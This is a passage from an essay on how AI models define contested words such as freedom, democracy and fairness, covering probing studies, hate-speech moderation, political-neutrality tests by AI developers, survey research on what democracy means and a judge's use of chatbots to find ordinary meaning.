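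Ceresa and Ceresa (2026), in *The Democratic Ontology Deficit*, looked for a default inside three small, older models. They think democracy depends on people acting in roles such as teacher, neighbour and citizen. They gave the models everyday judgment calls and measured whether the models' internal activity represented people more as holders of such roles or as independent individuals. In one model, civic role scored –0.05, while honesty scored 0.71 by the same method. They conclude that models default to individualism. But honesty is a hard benchmark to match because developers deliberately train for it. The result also doesn't show which conception of freedom the models use, since someone who sees people as independent individuals could hold any of the three.

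### Where free speech meets hate speech

How much a ban on hate speech limits free speech depends on what counts as hate speech. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared the working definitions of seven systems. They gave each system the same sentences and chose not to supply a definition. They built over 1.3 million sentences from templates, combining the same hateful phrases with 125 target groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, average scores ranged from 0.51 for Google's Perspective API to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation tool.

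Those averages are weak evidence of different definitions, because the systems' scores don't all measure the same thing. Some report how confident they are, and Perspective reports how toxic the text is. It is more informative to see how one system's score changes with the target. OpenAI's moderation tool gave an average of 0.81 when the sentences attacked Christians and 0.42 when they attacked "woke people". Mistral's tool gave 0.97 and 0.94. Perhaps OpenAI's tool mostly reserves the label for attacks on groups defined by religion, race and the like, while Mistral's applies it to attacks on any group. (Mistral's scores are so close to the maximum, however, that they leave little room for a difference.)

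Scores varied least for groups defined by sexual orientation, race or gender, and most for groups defined by level of education and for interest groups such as animal rights activists. So the systems largely agree on the standard cases of hate speech but disagree about which other groups count as its targets.

People's definitions vary in similar ways. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) broke 20 definitions of hate speech into 14 elements. Nearly all the definitions include a target and some kind of harmful content, but only some cover implicit hate or make exceptions. The researchers then added different definitions to the prompts of three small models. One, Mistral-7B, seemed to treat hate speech as much the same thing as offensive language. Telling it that attacks on someone's personality or opinions don't count cut its error rate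 on misleading but harmless sentences from 35 to 23 percent. Definitions didn't help every model, and Llama-3-8B did best on two of the three datasets without one.

Llama-3-8B also classified 94 percent of sentences opposing hate speech as hate speech, including one that calls people bigots for saying they hate gay people. Hardly anyone's conception of hate speech covers that sentence, and the hateful words in it probably triggered the label. A researcher who saw only the labels might mistake this error for a very broad conception of hate speech.

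### What the test formats hide

The approval questions about leaders forced a choice, as the difference-awareness tests did, because they offered four answers and no middle option. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tried adding a neutral midpoint to the F-scale and found no significant difference. That is reassuring about the F-scale, but choosing a midpoint is different from objecting to the question.

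They also asked each approval question only once per leader and language, at a setting that makes a model give its most likely answer nearly every time. A model that would otherwise approve of a leader 51 times out of 100 therefore looks the same as one that would approve 99 times, and that difference matters a lot for a default.

Free text avoids both problems but must be sorted. Wright and colleagues used models to sort it, and the people who checked a sample agreed only moderately on how coherent the groups of claims were. All their prompts were in English. For five of the eight countries they examined, the models' claims about national topics matched the English Wikipedia significantly better than the local-language one. A test in English could therefore miss a conception that the same model would use in another language.

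Wording matters too. In the role-model probe, a clearer definition changed the names. Developers have also released newer models since these studies, and Wright and colleagues found large jumps in variety between some generations. So the exact scores are probably out of date, even where the method is still good.

### A test that would separate the conceptions

None of these studies gives a model cases on which the three conceptions of freedom disagree. Such cases are easy to write:

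| Case | Non-interference | Self-mastery | Non-domination |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenant lives as she likes, but her landlord could evict her tomorrow on a whim | Free | Free | Unfree |
| A smoker whom nobody controls keeps obeying a craving he wants to be rid of | Free | Unfree | Free |
| A gambler has casinos turn him away, under a ban he asked for and can cancel with a month's notice | Unfree | Free | Free |

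Under each conception, exactly one of these people is unfree, so a model's answers would show which conception it was using. A researcher could ask about each person repeatedly and in free text, as with the freelancers' request. Follow-up questions about the facts, such as whether anyone is stopping the gambler, would show whether the model had misread the story. The cases also need variants, because some defenders of negative liberty would say a ban the gambler asked for doesn't interfere with him. A model might also call all three people unfree, which would suggest it combines the conceptions.

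The same approach would work for comparing the conceptions of democracy that Chinese and Western models use. The researcher could invent countries, so that real countries' reputations couldn't affect the answers, and give each one a different mixture of strengths. One might have clean elections but very unequal access to power, and another a single ruling party that consults the public widely and governs well. Every model would classify every country in both English and Mandarin. A model with a looser standard would classify more countries as democratic, while a model with a different conception would classify different ones as democratic. Testing both groups of models in both languages would also show how much of any difference comes from the developer and how much from the language of the prompt.

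## Answering with a neutral definition

If tests like these show that a model leans towards one conception, its developer could try to remove the lean by having the model define the word in terms that people with opposed values can accept, and then answer from that definition. A libertarian and a socialist who asked whether taxes reduce freedom would get the same definition of freedom, and both would recognise it as what they had been arguing about.

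### Why a developer might want one

The best argument for this policy is that a company like OpenAI, which serves more than a billion people, shouldn't settle a contested concept for all of them. Its staff could accept this even if they were certain that democracy requires equal access to power. A newspaper columnist can argue for one conception because readers know they are reading a columnist and can easily find another who disagrees. An assistant's definition reads more like a dictionary entry, and people encounter it while writing essays or dividing a payment.

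The policy also treats users as equals. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, give two related reasons for wanting neutral models. Neutrality leaves people free to make up their own minds, and it is hard to know which viewpoint is best when reasonable people disagree. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) similarly says that a model fails to respect users' independence if it argues more persuasively for one side, even subtly.

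Many users seem to want neutrality too, at least on US politics. Harrison (2025) reports a study by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two coauthors, in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in popular models. More users trusted the models after the models were prompted to take a more neutral stance.

### One formula for freedom

Freedom has the most promising neutral definition of the three concepts. In *Negative and Positive Freedom* (1967), MacCallum argued that all talk about the freedom of persons uses one concept with three parts: a person *x* is free from some obstacle *y* to do or become some thing *z*. Speakers often leave out a part because the context supplies it. Politicians who promise "freedom from hunger", for example, don't mention *z*. MacCallum pointed out that they want to remove obstacles for people who are trying to get enough food, and aren't proposing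 to feed people on hunger strike.

On this view, rival conceptions of freedom are different ways of filling the three places:

| Conception | Who is free (*x*) | From what (*y*) | To do what (*z*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | The person, with all their actual wants | Obstacles that other people create | Anything they might want to do |
| Positive | The person's rational or authentic self | Cravings, fears and ignorance, as well as outside obstacles | What that self would choose |
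| Republican (non-domination) | The person, with all their actual wants | Anyone's unchecked power to interfere, used or not | Anything they might want to do |

The republican conception is the hardest to fit into the neutral definition, because its supporters present it as an alternative to the other two. In an interview in *Grounding Equal Freedom* (Costella 2021), the political philosopher Ian Carter sees no reason why it shouldn't fit. He thinks it is a claim about *y*, namely that merely possible interference, however unlikely, can count as an obstacle.

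The formula can improve an assistant's answers. For example, the tenant lives as she likes, but her landlord could evict her on a whim. An assistant could say she is free from present interference to live as she likes, but not free from her landlord's power to evict her. Supporters of all three conceptions can accept that answer, and the user learns more from it than from "yes" or "no". MacCallum thought philosophers had caused a lot of confusion by asking when people are free without saying from what or to do what.

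### Whether the dispute has only moved

The formula does move the dispute, as MacCallum intended. If one person says a smoker is free and another says the craving makes him unfree, MacCallum would have them argue about whether the "person" is the whole smoker or only the part that wants to quit. He compared this to saying first that an apple is to the left of an orange, and then that the apple's seeds are to the left of the orange's seeds. The things compared have changed, but "to the left of" still means the same.

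MacCallum's formula helps philosophers see what they disagree about, but it helps an assistant less when the user's question depends on how one of the three places is filled, as it does if the user asks whether poverty makes people less free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several views of what counts as an obstacle. Friedrich Hayek thinks only obstacles that people create intentionally restrict freedom, so on his view a recession doesn't make anyone less free. Others also count unintended obstacles if somebody is responsible for them, and some count any inability. Hillel Steiner counts only physical impossibility, so on his view a robber who says "your money or your life" doesn't make the victim unfree to refuse by threatening them. The assistant can give the formula without offending anyone who holds these views, but it can't answer the question about poverty until it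 decides what an obstacle is.

In *A Third Concept of Liberty*, Skinner challenges the belief in a single overarching formula, which he describes as one of the most widely accepted claims about liberty. The formula is hard to apply to some accounts of positive liberty, which require people to actually take control of their lives, not just be able to. On those accounts, someone who faces no obstacles but drifts through life is unfree, and it is unclear which part of the formula covers what that person lacks. MacCallum could reply that whatever keeps the person drifting is an obstacle. But if anything can count as an obstacle, accepting the formula commits people to very little.

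### Definitions without value words

The political philosopher Felix Oppenheim wanted more informative definitions. In what he called "conceptual reconstruction", he tried to define political words without any evaluative terms, so that people could use them whatever their values. Schliesser, in *Ernest Nagel & Felix Oppenheim Respond to Leo Strauss*, explains that Oppenheim wanted to help people with different political views communicate better and to let social scientists describe a society without judging it. Oppenheim regarded his definitions as stipulations, which can be more or less useful but not true or false, and he allowed them to depart from ordinary language.

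A neutral definition of freedom uses a causal test. A person is unfree to do something if another person's action has made them unable to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people with different moral views can then agree on whether someone is unfree, because they only need to know what caused the inability. The main alternative is to ask whether somebody is morally responsible for the obstacle, which brings back the moral disagreement.

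Oppenheim's project depends on separating facts from values. He relied on the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who distinguished judging how far something fits a description from approving or disapproving of it. "These two people have the same income" is a judgment of the first kind, and Oppenheim thought equality could be descriptive in this way. Fairness is harder to treat this way. A model can say descriptively that a split gives each freelancer 90 dollars an hour, but someone who asks whether the split is fair wants to know more than the hourly rate. If the model stipulates that "fair" means "the same amount per hour", a colleague with large debts will reply that this definition is exactly what is in dispute.

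Schliesser expects value-free definitions to be more useful to social scientists than to people in the middle of a political argument. He allows that they could also help people who trust each other and want to reach a deal. The three freelancers might fit this description, if they would rather agree on definitions than argue about justice. Most users who ask an assistant about democracy haven't agreed to use any particular definitions.

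Carter's terminology helps to explain what goes wrong. He calls a concept *value-free* if its definition contains no ethically evaluative terms. It is *value-neutral* if it doesn't imply that one of a given set of ethical positions is better than the others. A concept is either value-free or not, but neutrality comes in degrees, because it depends on how many positions are in the set. The two can come apart:

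- Schumpeter's definition of democracy as competition for votes is close to value-free. But people use "democracy" as praise, so a model that adopts the definition favours those who care most about elections over those who care most about equal access to power.
- "Fairness means giving each person what they are due" contains an obviously evaluative word. It is still fairly neutral, because people who want shares by hours and people who want shares by need can both accept it.

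A developer therefore can't show that a definition is neutral by pointing out that it contains only facts. Carter calls a definition *value-independent* if someone can justify it without appealing to any ethical considerations, and he thinks a value-free definition needn't be value-independent. For example, a company could adopt Schumpeter's definition because it believes it shouldn't influence people's politics, which is an ethical reason.

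Other definitions look value-free but contain a moral judgment. Carter objects to defining freedom as the absence of constraints that violate people's rights, a definition he attributes to both the libertarian Nozick and the egalitarian Dworkin. A model using Nozick's version would have to decide whether people are entitled to their pre-tax income before it could say whether a tax reduces freedom. The libertarian and the socialist disagree about that entitlement, so the definition would not settle their dispute.

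A developer faces a trade-off between neutrality and definite answers. "Rule by the people" and MacCallum's formula are neutral between many conceptions because they leave so much open, so they seldom settle whether a particular case counts as democracy or freedom. Schumpeter's and Oppenheim's definitions can settle such cases, but only by choosing a conception.

### Aim, justification and effect

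A model that can't be neutral in every way might still be neutral in some. Philosophers distinguish three kinds of neutrality, all of which Fisher and colleagues discuss. *Neutrality of aim* means not intending to favour any side. *Neutrality of justification* means not basing the decision on the claim that one side's values are better. *Neutrality of effect* means that no side gains.

Suppose a user asks about the country with clean elections where every prime minister for a century has come from the same four families. The model replies, "A democracy is a country whose people choose and remove their government in free, competitive elections. This country holds such elections, so it is a democracy."

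This reply can be neutral in aim, because nobody at the developer wants to help the four families and most of the staff have never heard of them. It can also be neutral in justification, since the developer might have chosen the definition because researchers can check elections more easily than access to power. Someone who thinks elections are overrated could accept that reason.

The effect is still one-sided. The governing party can quote the reply in its leaflets, and reformers who say their country isn't yet a democracy have to rebut the model's answer as well as the government's. If the model had said "no", the reformers would have gained instead. Refusing to answer probably wouldn't be neutral in effect either, since Fisher and colleagues point out that inaction tends to favour whoever is already stronger.

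So a developer that promised neutral effects would almost certainly break its promise. Neutrality of aim is easier to achieve but hard for outsiders to check, and it doesn't cover any lean that a model picked up by accident from its training text. The US executive order on "woke" AI has this gap. Neutrality of justification is probably the most useful standard of the three. A company can publish its reasons for a definition, and critics can check whether those reasons depend on one conception being best. Fisher and colleagues grant that this kind of neutrality may be possible, if one accepts that it rests on values such as tolerance.

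### How OpenAI and Anthropic measure neutrality

The companies' simpler tests measure whether a model treats the American left and right alike. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics drawn from US party platforms and cultural disputes. The five questions on each topic range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative question begins with the claim that the country is being invaded.

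An OpenAI model, GPT-5 thinking, then scored each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1. It checked for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully than the other, and refusing to answer without a good reason. OpenAI gives worst-case scores of 0.138 for its older model o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and says that the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. Charged questions produced more bias than neutral ones, with charged liberal questions producing the most. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity didn't score zero.

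OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT's answers show signs of political bias, but most conversations aren't political. If one answer in a hundred were about politics, up to 1 percent of those answers could be biased. And if ChatGPT always divided money by hours worked, a test for political bias would probably not detect it.

Anthropic's November 2025 test of political even-handedness used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair raised the same issue, such as healthcare policy, once from the left and once from the right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers were equally helpful, detailed and well supported. A model that wrote three full paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score poorly. The scores were 97 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for xAI's Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5,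 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Meta's Llama 4.

The models weren't all tested under the same conditions. The Claude models had standing instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no standing instructions, and Anthropic says such instructions can make an appreciable difference. Anthropic also counted how often models acknowledged the opposing view. Opus 4.1 did so in 46 percent of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 35 percent. A model can therefore score 95 percent for even-handedness while giving one-sided answers more than half the time, as long as it is equally one-sided for both parties. One-sided answers are reasonable when users have asked for a persuasive essay, but they are very different from neutral definitions.

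All these models now have successors, so the designs matter more than the scores. Neither design can detect a conception that both parties share. For example, a model might be asked for one essay arguing that voter identification laws strengthen democracy and another arguing that they weaken it. It might write about fraud in the first and eligible people who can't vote in the second, and assume in both that democracy consists of clean elections. The model would get full marks without mentioning equal access to power or public deliberation.

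### Who decides which viewpoints are legitimate

The scoring instructions also contain contested words. OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", and Anthropic wants Claude to present several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus". A grader applying OpenAI's rule to an answer about democracy must first decide whether the Chinese government's conception is legitimate, because omitting it counts as bias only if it is legitimate. Governments also define bias. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) observes that the US executive order's definition of political bias points towards supporting the government's own position on contentious issues such as diversity policy.

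The graders in Anthropic's test applied the contested word "even-handed" differently. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports a second round of grading, in which GPT-5 graded a sample of 250 prompts. The two graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers as even-handed when one was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

The companies can reasonably reply that any measure of bias needs some words that call for judgment, and that people can apply such words reliably to clear cases, just as they can agree that a bribed judge is unfair. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for human graders in a similar exercise. It also published its prompts and grading instructions, so a critic who rejects its idea of even-handedness can rerun the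 test with another. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes feedback sessions with users and civil society groups from across the political spectrum.

The 92 percent agreement is less impressive than it looks because most pairs passed. Two graders who each passed 90 percent of pairs at random would agree 82 percent of the time. Graders can also agree because they learned from similar text, and they may then share a blind spot about the same conception. Publishing the instructions is the stronger part of the reply because it lets outsiders look for blind spots. The tests are good at catching a model that writes well for one party and badly for the other, but they weren't designed to find out what a model means by "democracy".

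### Approximating neutrality

Fisher and colleagues think the companies can only approximate the neutrality they are pursuing. They argue that taking a neutral stance means endorsing values such as tolerance and civility, and that the political centre is a position like any other. Neutrality is also technically difficult because training data and human raters have biases. Models also choose their words partly at random, so one that is neutral on average can still give a biased answer.

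These arguments succeed against neutrality between all possible views, but Carter's definition never required that. A definition can be neutral between the five conceptions of democracy that V-Dem measures without being neutral towards someone who rejects tolerance. Fisher and colleagues accept something similar when they quote the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". They propose eight techniques for getting closer to it. Applied to the question of whether a country is a democracy, the techniques would work roughly like this:

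| Technique | What happens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | The user learns nothing |
| Avoidance | The model describes the voting system and gives no verdict | The choice of facts can still suggest one |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents every reasonable view | Somebody has to decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | The model gives a verdict and labels its slant | The label doesn't remove the slant |
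| Uniform neutrality | Every user gets the same answer | It may be the same one-sided answer |
| Reflective neutrality | The model adopts the user's own outlook | It may reinforce the user's biases |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's usual leanings | They can influence even users who know about them |
| Neutrality through diversity | Different models have different leanings | Most current models lean the same way |

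None of the eight is a neutral definition. An answer in MacCallum's style comes closest to avoidance, since it gives accurate information but no verdict. It is still better than most avoidance because the user learns what the verdict would depend on.

The researchers also tested which techniques models already used. On questions of political opinion, GPT-4o presented several viewpoints 99.3 percent of the time. The researchers wanted plain answers to questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but GPT-4o gave them only 64.6 percent of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet offered several viewpoints on 68.8 percent of the human rights questions and avoided another 16.7 percent. Those models are old, but a developer that trains a model to be neutral still has to decide where neutrality stops, and that is also a contested judgment. For example, the Declaration includes a right to genuine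 periodic elections, so a model that simply affirms that right has already accepted part of the electoral conception of democracy.

Fisher and colleagues suggest that developers publish a "political nutrition label" for each model, listing its leanings on several dimensions, with different labels for different countries and languages. They have ideologies in mind, but a label could also list conceptions. It might state that a model usually calls a country democratic if its elections are clean, and usually divides shared earnings by hours worked. A developer could fill in the label from its own tests without having to claim that any of these defaults were neutral.

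## Answering with the most common usage

A developer could also have a model use "democracy" the way most people do. The developer would then need to survey how people use the word, but wouldn't need a theory of democracy. Anthropic already leans this way for moral words, since its constitution uses "ethical" to mean whatever the word normally means.

Assuming the most common meaning is a reasonable guess at what the user wants. If 70 percent of users mean the same thing by a word, a model that always assumes that meaning will be right for 70 percent of them, and no other fixed assumption will do better. The policy also suits a company that doesn't want to impose its staff's politics, because the company can answer critics with data on how people use the word.

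The developer has to pick a population, measure how its members use the word, and measure again when usage changes. Picking the population means deciding whose usage counts, so the policy leaves more to the developer's judgment than it seems to.

### What people in six countries mean by democracy

Simple survey questions don't measure usage well. Most people agree that free elections are essential to democracy, but they often say the same about free speech and equal rights. Looking at which real countries people call democratic doesn't help much either. Countries with free elections usually have free speech too, so it is hard to tell which of the two makes people call them democratic.

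Chu, Williamson and Yeung avoided this problem in *People Consistently View Elections and Civil Liberties as Key Components of Democracy* (*Science*, 2024) by running a *conjoint experiment*, in which people compare fictional cases with randomly assigned features. In 2023, they surveyed 6,150 people, about a thousand each in Egypt, India, Italy, Japan, Thailand and the United States. Each person read descriptions of two countries, chose the more democratic one and rated both from 1 to 10, then did the same with two more pairs. The descriptions covered nine features, each with three versions. Elections, for example, could be free and fair, biased towards the group in power, or non-existent.

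Because chance sets every feature separately, the fictional countries with free elections are no more likely than the others to have free speech or equal incomes. If people still choose them more often, elections must be the reason. The effect of elections is therefore

$$P(\text{chosen} \mid \text{free elections}) - P(\text{chosen} \mid \text{no elections})$$

averaged over all the other features. It came to 17 percentage points, which is the difference between, say, 41 and 58 percent. These were the four features that mattered most:

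| Feature | Comparison | Average effect (points) | Range across countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | Free and fair, or none | 17 | 13–20 |
| Civil liberties | Strongly protected, or not at all | 16 | 13–21 |
| Rights of men and women | Equal, or highly unequal | 14 | 8–19 |
| Rich and poor | Generally equal, or highly unequal | 10 | 6–14 |

The study's design helps explain why a feature that is supposed to define democracy had an effect of only 17 points. People were weighing nine features at once, and in about a third of the pairs both countries had the same kind of elections. Leaving those pairs out should raise the effect to about 25 points.

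Checks on the leader by courts and the legislature mattered somewhat less than elections. Citizens' obedience to the government and the influence of experts mattered little. Chu and colleagues therefore found little sign that authoritarian governments have persuaded people to redefine democracy, even in Egypt and Thailand. The results were similar for young and old, left and right, and people who preferred China or the United States as a world power.

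The title of the University of Oxford's *New study reveals a global consensus on what democracy means* overstates this evidence. The study covered no country in South America or sub-Saharan Africa, and the researchers accept that people in China or Vietnam might answer differently. Elections and civil liberties also ranked above women's rights in the combined sample, but the difference was too small to be statistically reliable. Chu and colleagues class equal rights for men and women as an outcome of good government, outside the traditional definition of democracy, while others class them as a civil liberty. How traditional the public's conception looks therefore depends partly on how researchers classify equal rights, which are one of its most important parts.

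### Why other surveys find disagreement

Other political scientists think people's conceptions differ a lot. In the World Values Survey, which covers more than 90 countries, people rate how essential various features are to democracy on a scale from 1 to 10. About 45 percent gave free elections a 10, and slightly more gave equal rights for women a 10. About 5 percent considered rule by the army or by religious authorities highly essential. In a separate national survey in Russia, 31 percent weren't sure what democracy meant.

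People's views of what is essential to democracy correlate with how much they support it. On a support scale that runs to about 4, people who saw free elections as essential scored 3.2, compared with 2.5 for those who didn't. The gap was smaller between people who saw redistribution as essential and those who didn't (3.3 against 2.9). These views may not cause the support, since people who already like democracy may be more likely to credit it with good things.

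An experiment in Poland in 2021, when the governing party was bringing courts and public media under its control, came closer to measuring behaviour. The researchers measured the conceptions of democracy held by 1,979 people and had them choose twelve times between two fictional candidates, who differed in party, policies and views on judges and public media. The more liberal a person's conception, the more often they chose candidates who wanted independent judges and media. People with majoritarian or authoritarian conceptions gave less weight to candidates' views on judges and the media, but mostly didn't seek out candidates who shared their conception.

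Both sets of findings can be true, partly because a conjoint experiment measures average effects. If elections raised the chance of being chosen by 34 points for half the public and by nothing for the other half, the average would still be 17. Comparing groups doesn't rule out such a split. In Poland, the party people supported explained less than 4 percent of the variation in their conceptions, so two parties' supporters could look alike on average while disagreeing among themselves.

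The experiments also asked about different things. Chu and colleagues compared free elections with none at all, while the Polish candidates disagreed about who should appoint judges. People could easily agree that a country without elections is undemocratic and still disagree about a government that picks its own judges, which is the kind of step governments tend to take when they weaken democracy gradually. The descriptions in the six-country study used phrases such as "freely and fairly contested", which respondents could interpret differently. Chu and colleagues suggest finding out what people think makes an election free and fair.

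So theorists can dispute a concept on which the public largely agrees. Gallie refused to put elections first, V-Dem's researchers insist on it, and the public seems closer to V-Dem. Common usage is therefore a reasonable default for democracy in the clearer cases. A model can tell a user that a country without elections or free speech isn't a democracy, and most people in all six countries would probably agree. Common usage is less helpful for sorting 180 countries into democracies and non-democracies, because the experiment shows what makes one country more democratic than another, not how democratic a country must be to count as a democracy.

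The policy looks weaker for fairness. Han and colleagues described shares of pirate treasure to 150 people, who split almost evenly on some kinds of share. A developer who followed the majority on those would be siding with only slightly more than half of the respondents.

### The judge and the trampoline

American judges have long tried to follow common usage. They often read a law or contract by its *ordinary meaning*, as an ordinary speaker of English would understand it. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested in court that the most useful method would probably be to poll 100 ordinary speakers. Judges rarely have the time or money for that, so they usually rely on dictionaries and their own intuitions.

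In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024), Judge Kevin Newsom tried using chatbots to interpret the word "landscaping" in an insurance policy. James Snell, who was insured for landscaping, had installed an in-ground trampoline with a retaining wall and a wooden border, and his insurer refused to cover a claim over a child's injury. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the insurer because Snell had stated in his application that he didn't build recreational equipment, so it never had to define landscaping. But Newsom had already spent many hours on the word, and he wrote a separate opinion about his use of chatbots.

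The dictionaries had left him unsure whether landscaping had to involve plants or be decorative, so he asked two chatbots in order to find the common usage. ChatGPT's answer was that installing the trampoline could be considered part of landscaping, which relied on one meaning of the word without stating it. The answer from Google's Bard was that it depended on how broadly one defined the word and was "a matter of opinion".

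Newsom's verdict on the practice was "a pretty firm 'maybe'". His main argument for it was that models learn from an enormous range of ordinary writing, from novels to comment threads, so they can predict how people normally use words. They are also much cheaper than surveys, and a judge who publishes the questions and answers may be more open than one who picks a convenient dictionary definition without explaining why. Newsom wanted judges to treat models as one aid among several, vary the wording of their questions, and consult more than one model.

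Purushothama and colleagues tested the idea on 138 insurance disputes that about 1,300 Americans had already judged. They asked 15 models about each dispute in nine wordings, such as "is John covered—yes or no?" and "do you disagree that John is covered?" In all but 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, the model gave both answers at least once. Some of the wordings would confuse people too, but even without the four most troublesome, the models answered consistently only a third of the time.

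The best model, GPT-4, predicted the majority's answer in 83 percent of disputes, while always guessing "covered" would have been right in 61 percent. In one dispute, a sculptor's bathtub cracked and the paint in it ruined her walls. GPT-4 answered with high confidence that her insurance cover for a sudden flow of water "from an internal source" applied, but only 17 percent of people agreed.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, but Purushothama and colleagues report that GPT-5 still didn't match people's judgments well when allowed to reason first, though it was fairly stable across wordings. *Speaking of Language* (2026) similarly reports that newer models still sometimes give implausible answers to yes-or-no questions. Judges are imperfect too, and Purushothama and colleagues describe a study by Martínez that found GPT-4 matched the views of ordinary people at least as well as courts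 did.

A developer could mostly avoid these errors by surveying people directly. That wouldn't answer Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who object to the assumption that "landscaping" has one correct meaning for a model to find. Even a perfectly accurate model would skip the public reasoning they value in courts. Their objection is serious, but in contract disputes the court has to decide somehow, and it seems reasonable to hold an insurer to what most of its customers would have understood.

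### Whose usage, and when

ChatGPT gave Newsom only one meaning of "toboggan", a sled. In parts of the American South and Midlands, it also means a knitted hat. Newsom advised people to mention the context in their question, which works if they already know that the word's meaning varies by region. He also worried that people with little internet access contribute less of the text that models learn from.

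The usage of contested words also varies between populations. In India, equal rights for men and women ranked among the three most important features of democracy, but in the United States they did not. Suppose a user in each country asks, in English, which of two countries is more democratic, when one has freer elections and the other treats women more equally. If the model follows national usage, the two users may get opposite answers. If it follows the usage of all English speakers, at least one of them may get an answer based on other people's conception. The developer can't learn from a survey which population's usage to follow. Where a government controls what people read, common usage may partly reflect the government's usage.

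The most common conception of a word may be held by only a minority of speakers. If five conceptions are held by 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent of speakers, the most common one is the wrong guess for 70 percent of them. Combining the most popular features doesn't solve this, because the result can be stricter than anyone's own definition. One person might think democracy needs free elections and independent courts, a second free elections and equal access to power, and a third independent courts and equal access to power. Each feature has two-thirds support, so the combined definition requires all three, although each person requires only two.

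A model that always follows the majority also leaves minority conceptions out of its answers, including some that later become the most common. In the late nineteenth century, such a model would have told campaigners for women's suffrage that they already lived in a democracy, because common usage applied the word to countries where women could not vote.

Common usage is also hard to measure independently of AI models once people read a lot of AI text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that when a model's reading of a word circulates through documents and tools, it can become a convention that is hard to revise. They give no measurements, but an example shows how this could happen. Suppose 60 percent of texts use a word in one sense and 40 percent in another, and a model favours the likelier sense by squaring and renormalising the probabilities, so that it uses the first sense 69 percent of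 the time. If half of all new text comes from models and people copy the mixture they read, the first sense rises to 65 percent after one round, 71 after two and 78 after three, without anyone having argued for it. Real usage won't follow such a simple rule, but a developer who updated the default from recent web text could be measuring its own model's influence.

Courts partly avoid this problem because they look for the meaning a word had when the parties signed the contract. A developer could also fix a date, but its model would then keep using "democracy" as people did in, say, 2023, even if people later changed their minds for good reasons.

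Finally, people don't always stand by their first use of a word. Someone may call an equal split of the 9,000 dollars fair, then change their mind after learning that one freelancer did half the work. A survey records only the first answer. The developer could survey people after they have heard the arguments, but somebody would have to choose the arguments, and the result would no longer be common usage.

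A judge interpreting the word "landscaping" mostly needs to know what people ordinarily mean by it. But the freelancer who asks whether 1,800 dollars was fair usually wants to know whether there is good reason to complain. Learning that 60 percent of people would call the payment fair is useful, although the other 40 percent may have the better argument.

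## Naming the rival conceptions in the answer

A freelancer who hears only that 60 percent of people would call $1,800 fair may never learn what the other 40 percent would say. An assistant can prevent this by mentioning the disagreement. But every caveat takes up the user's time, and most users have already used an assistant that adds too many. Whether a caveat is worth that time depends on how much harm it would do to choose one conception without telling the user.

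### The case against silent choice

Gur-Arieh and colleagues have made the fullest case, in their work on ambiguity collapse. They sort the harms of letting a model settle a word's meaning into three levels:

- **Process.** People lose the chance to do the thinking themselves. A Khan Academy chatbot, asked about the green light in *The Great Gatsby*, gave a single settled meaning for a symbol that students could have puzzled over. (The chatbot was apparently answering in character as Gatsby, who might well have had a definite view.)
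- **Output.** People act on reasons they didn't choose. A hiring manager asks which applicant is most "qualified", which could mean the most productive, the best colleague or the likeliest leader. The model ranks the applicants by whatever it treats as important, and the manager takes the ranking for an objective assessment.
- **Ecosystem.** The shared vocabulary suffers. If a model explains "equality" to one user as identical treatment and to another as equal opportunity, the two may later talk past each other without realising it.

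Gur-Arieh and colleagues worry more about models than about people partly because a model influences so many people and its reading can't be appealed. They add that people tend to argue with a friend's opinion but accept a model's confident prose as the final answer. The paper hardly discusses dictionaries, but part of its argument applies to them, since a dictionary also reaches millions of people. However, a dictionary usually prints several numbered senses, so the reader can see that there was more than one to choose from.

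They concede that a model often has to choose one interpretation to be useful at all, and they object only when the choice leads to one of the harms. So their argument doesn't support adding a caveat to every answer.

It also rests on uneven evidence. Researchers have measured some parts of it, such as the different scores that moderation systems give the same hateful sentences, or the weaker reasoning of students who learn with a chatbot. But the student studies measured the effect of using AI in general, which is much broader than the effect of having a model settle an ambiguous word. The case for ecosystem harms relies mostly on analogy. For example, Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that people who let models settle meanings may lose their tolerance for ambiguity, much as heavy users of satellite navigation form weaker memories of places. This is plausible but unproven, and they call for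 research that measures these harms.

### Whether users absorb a model's framing

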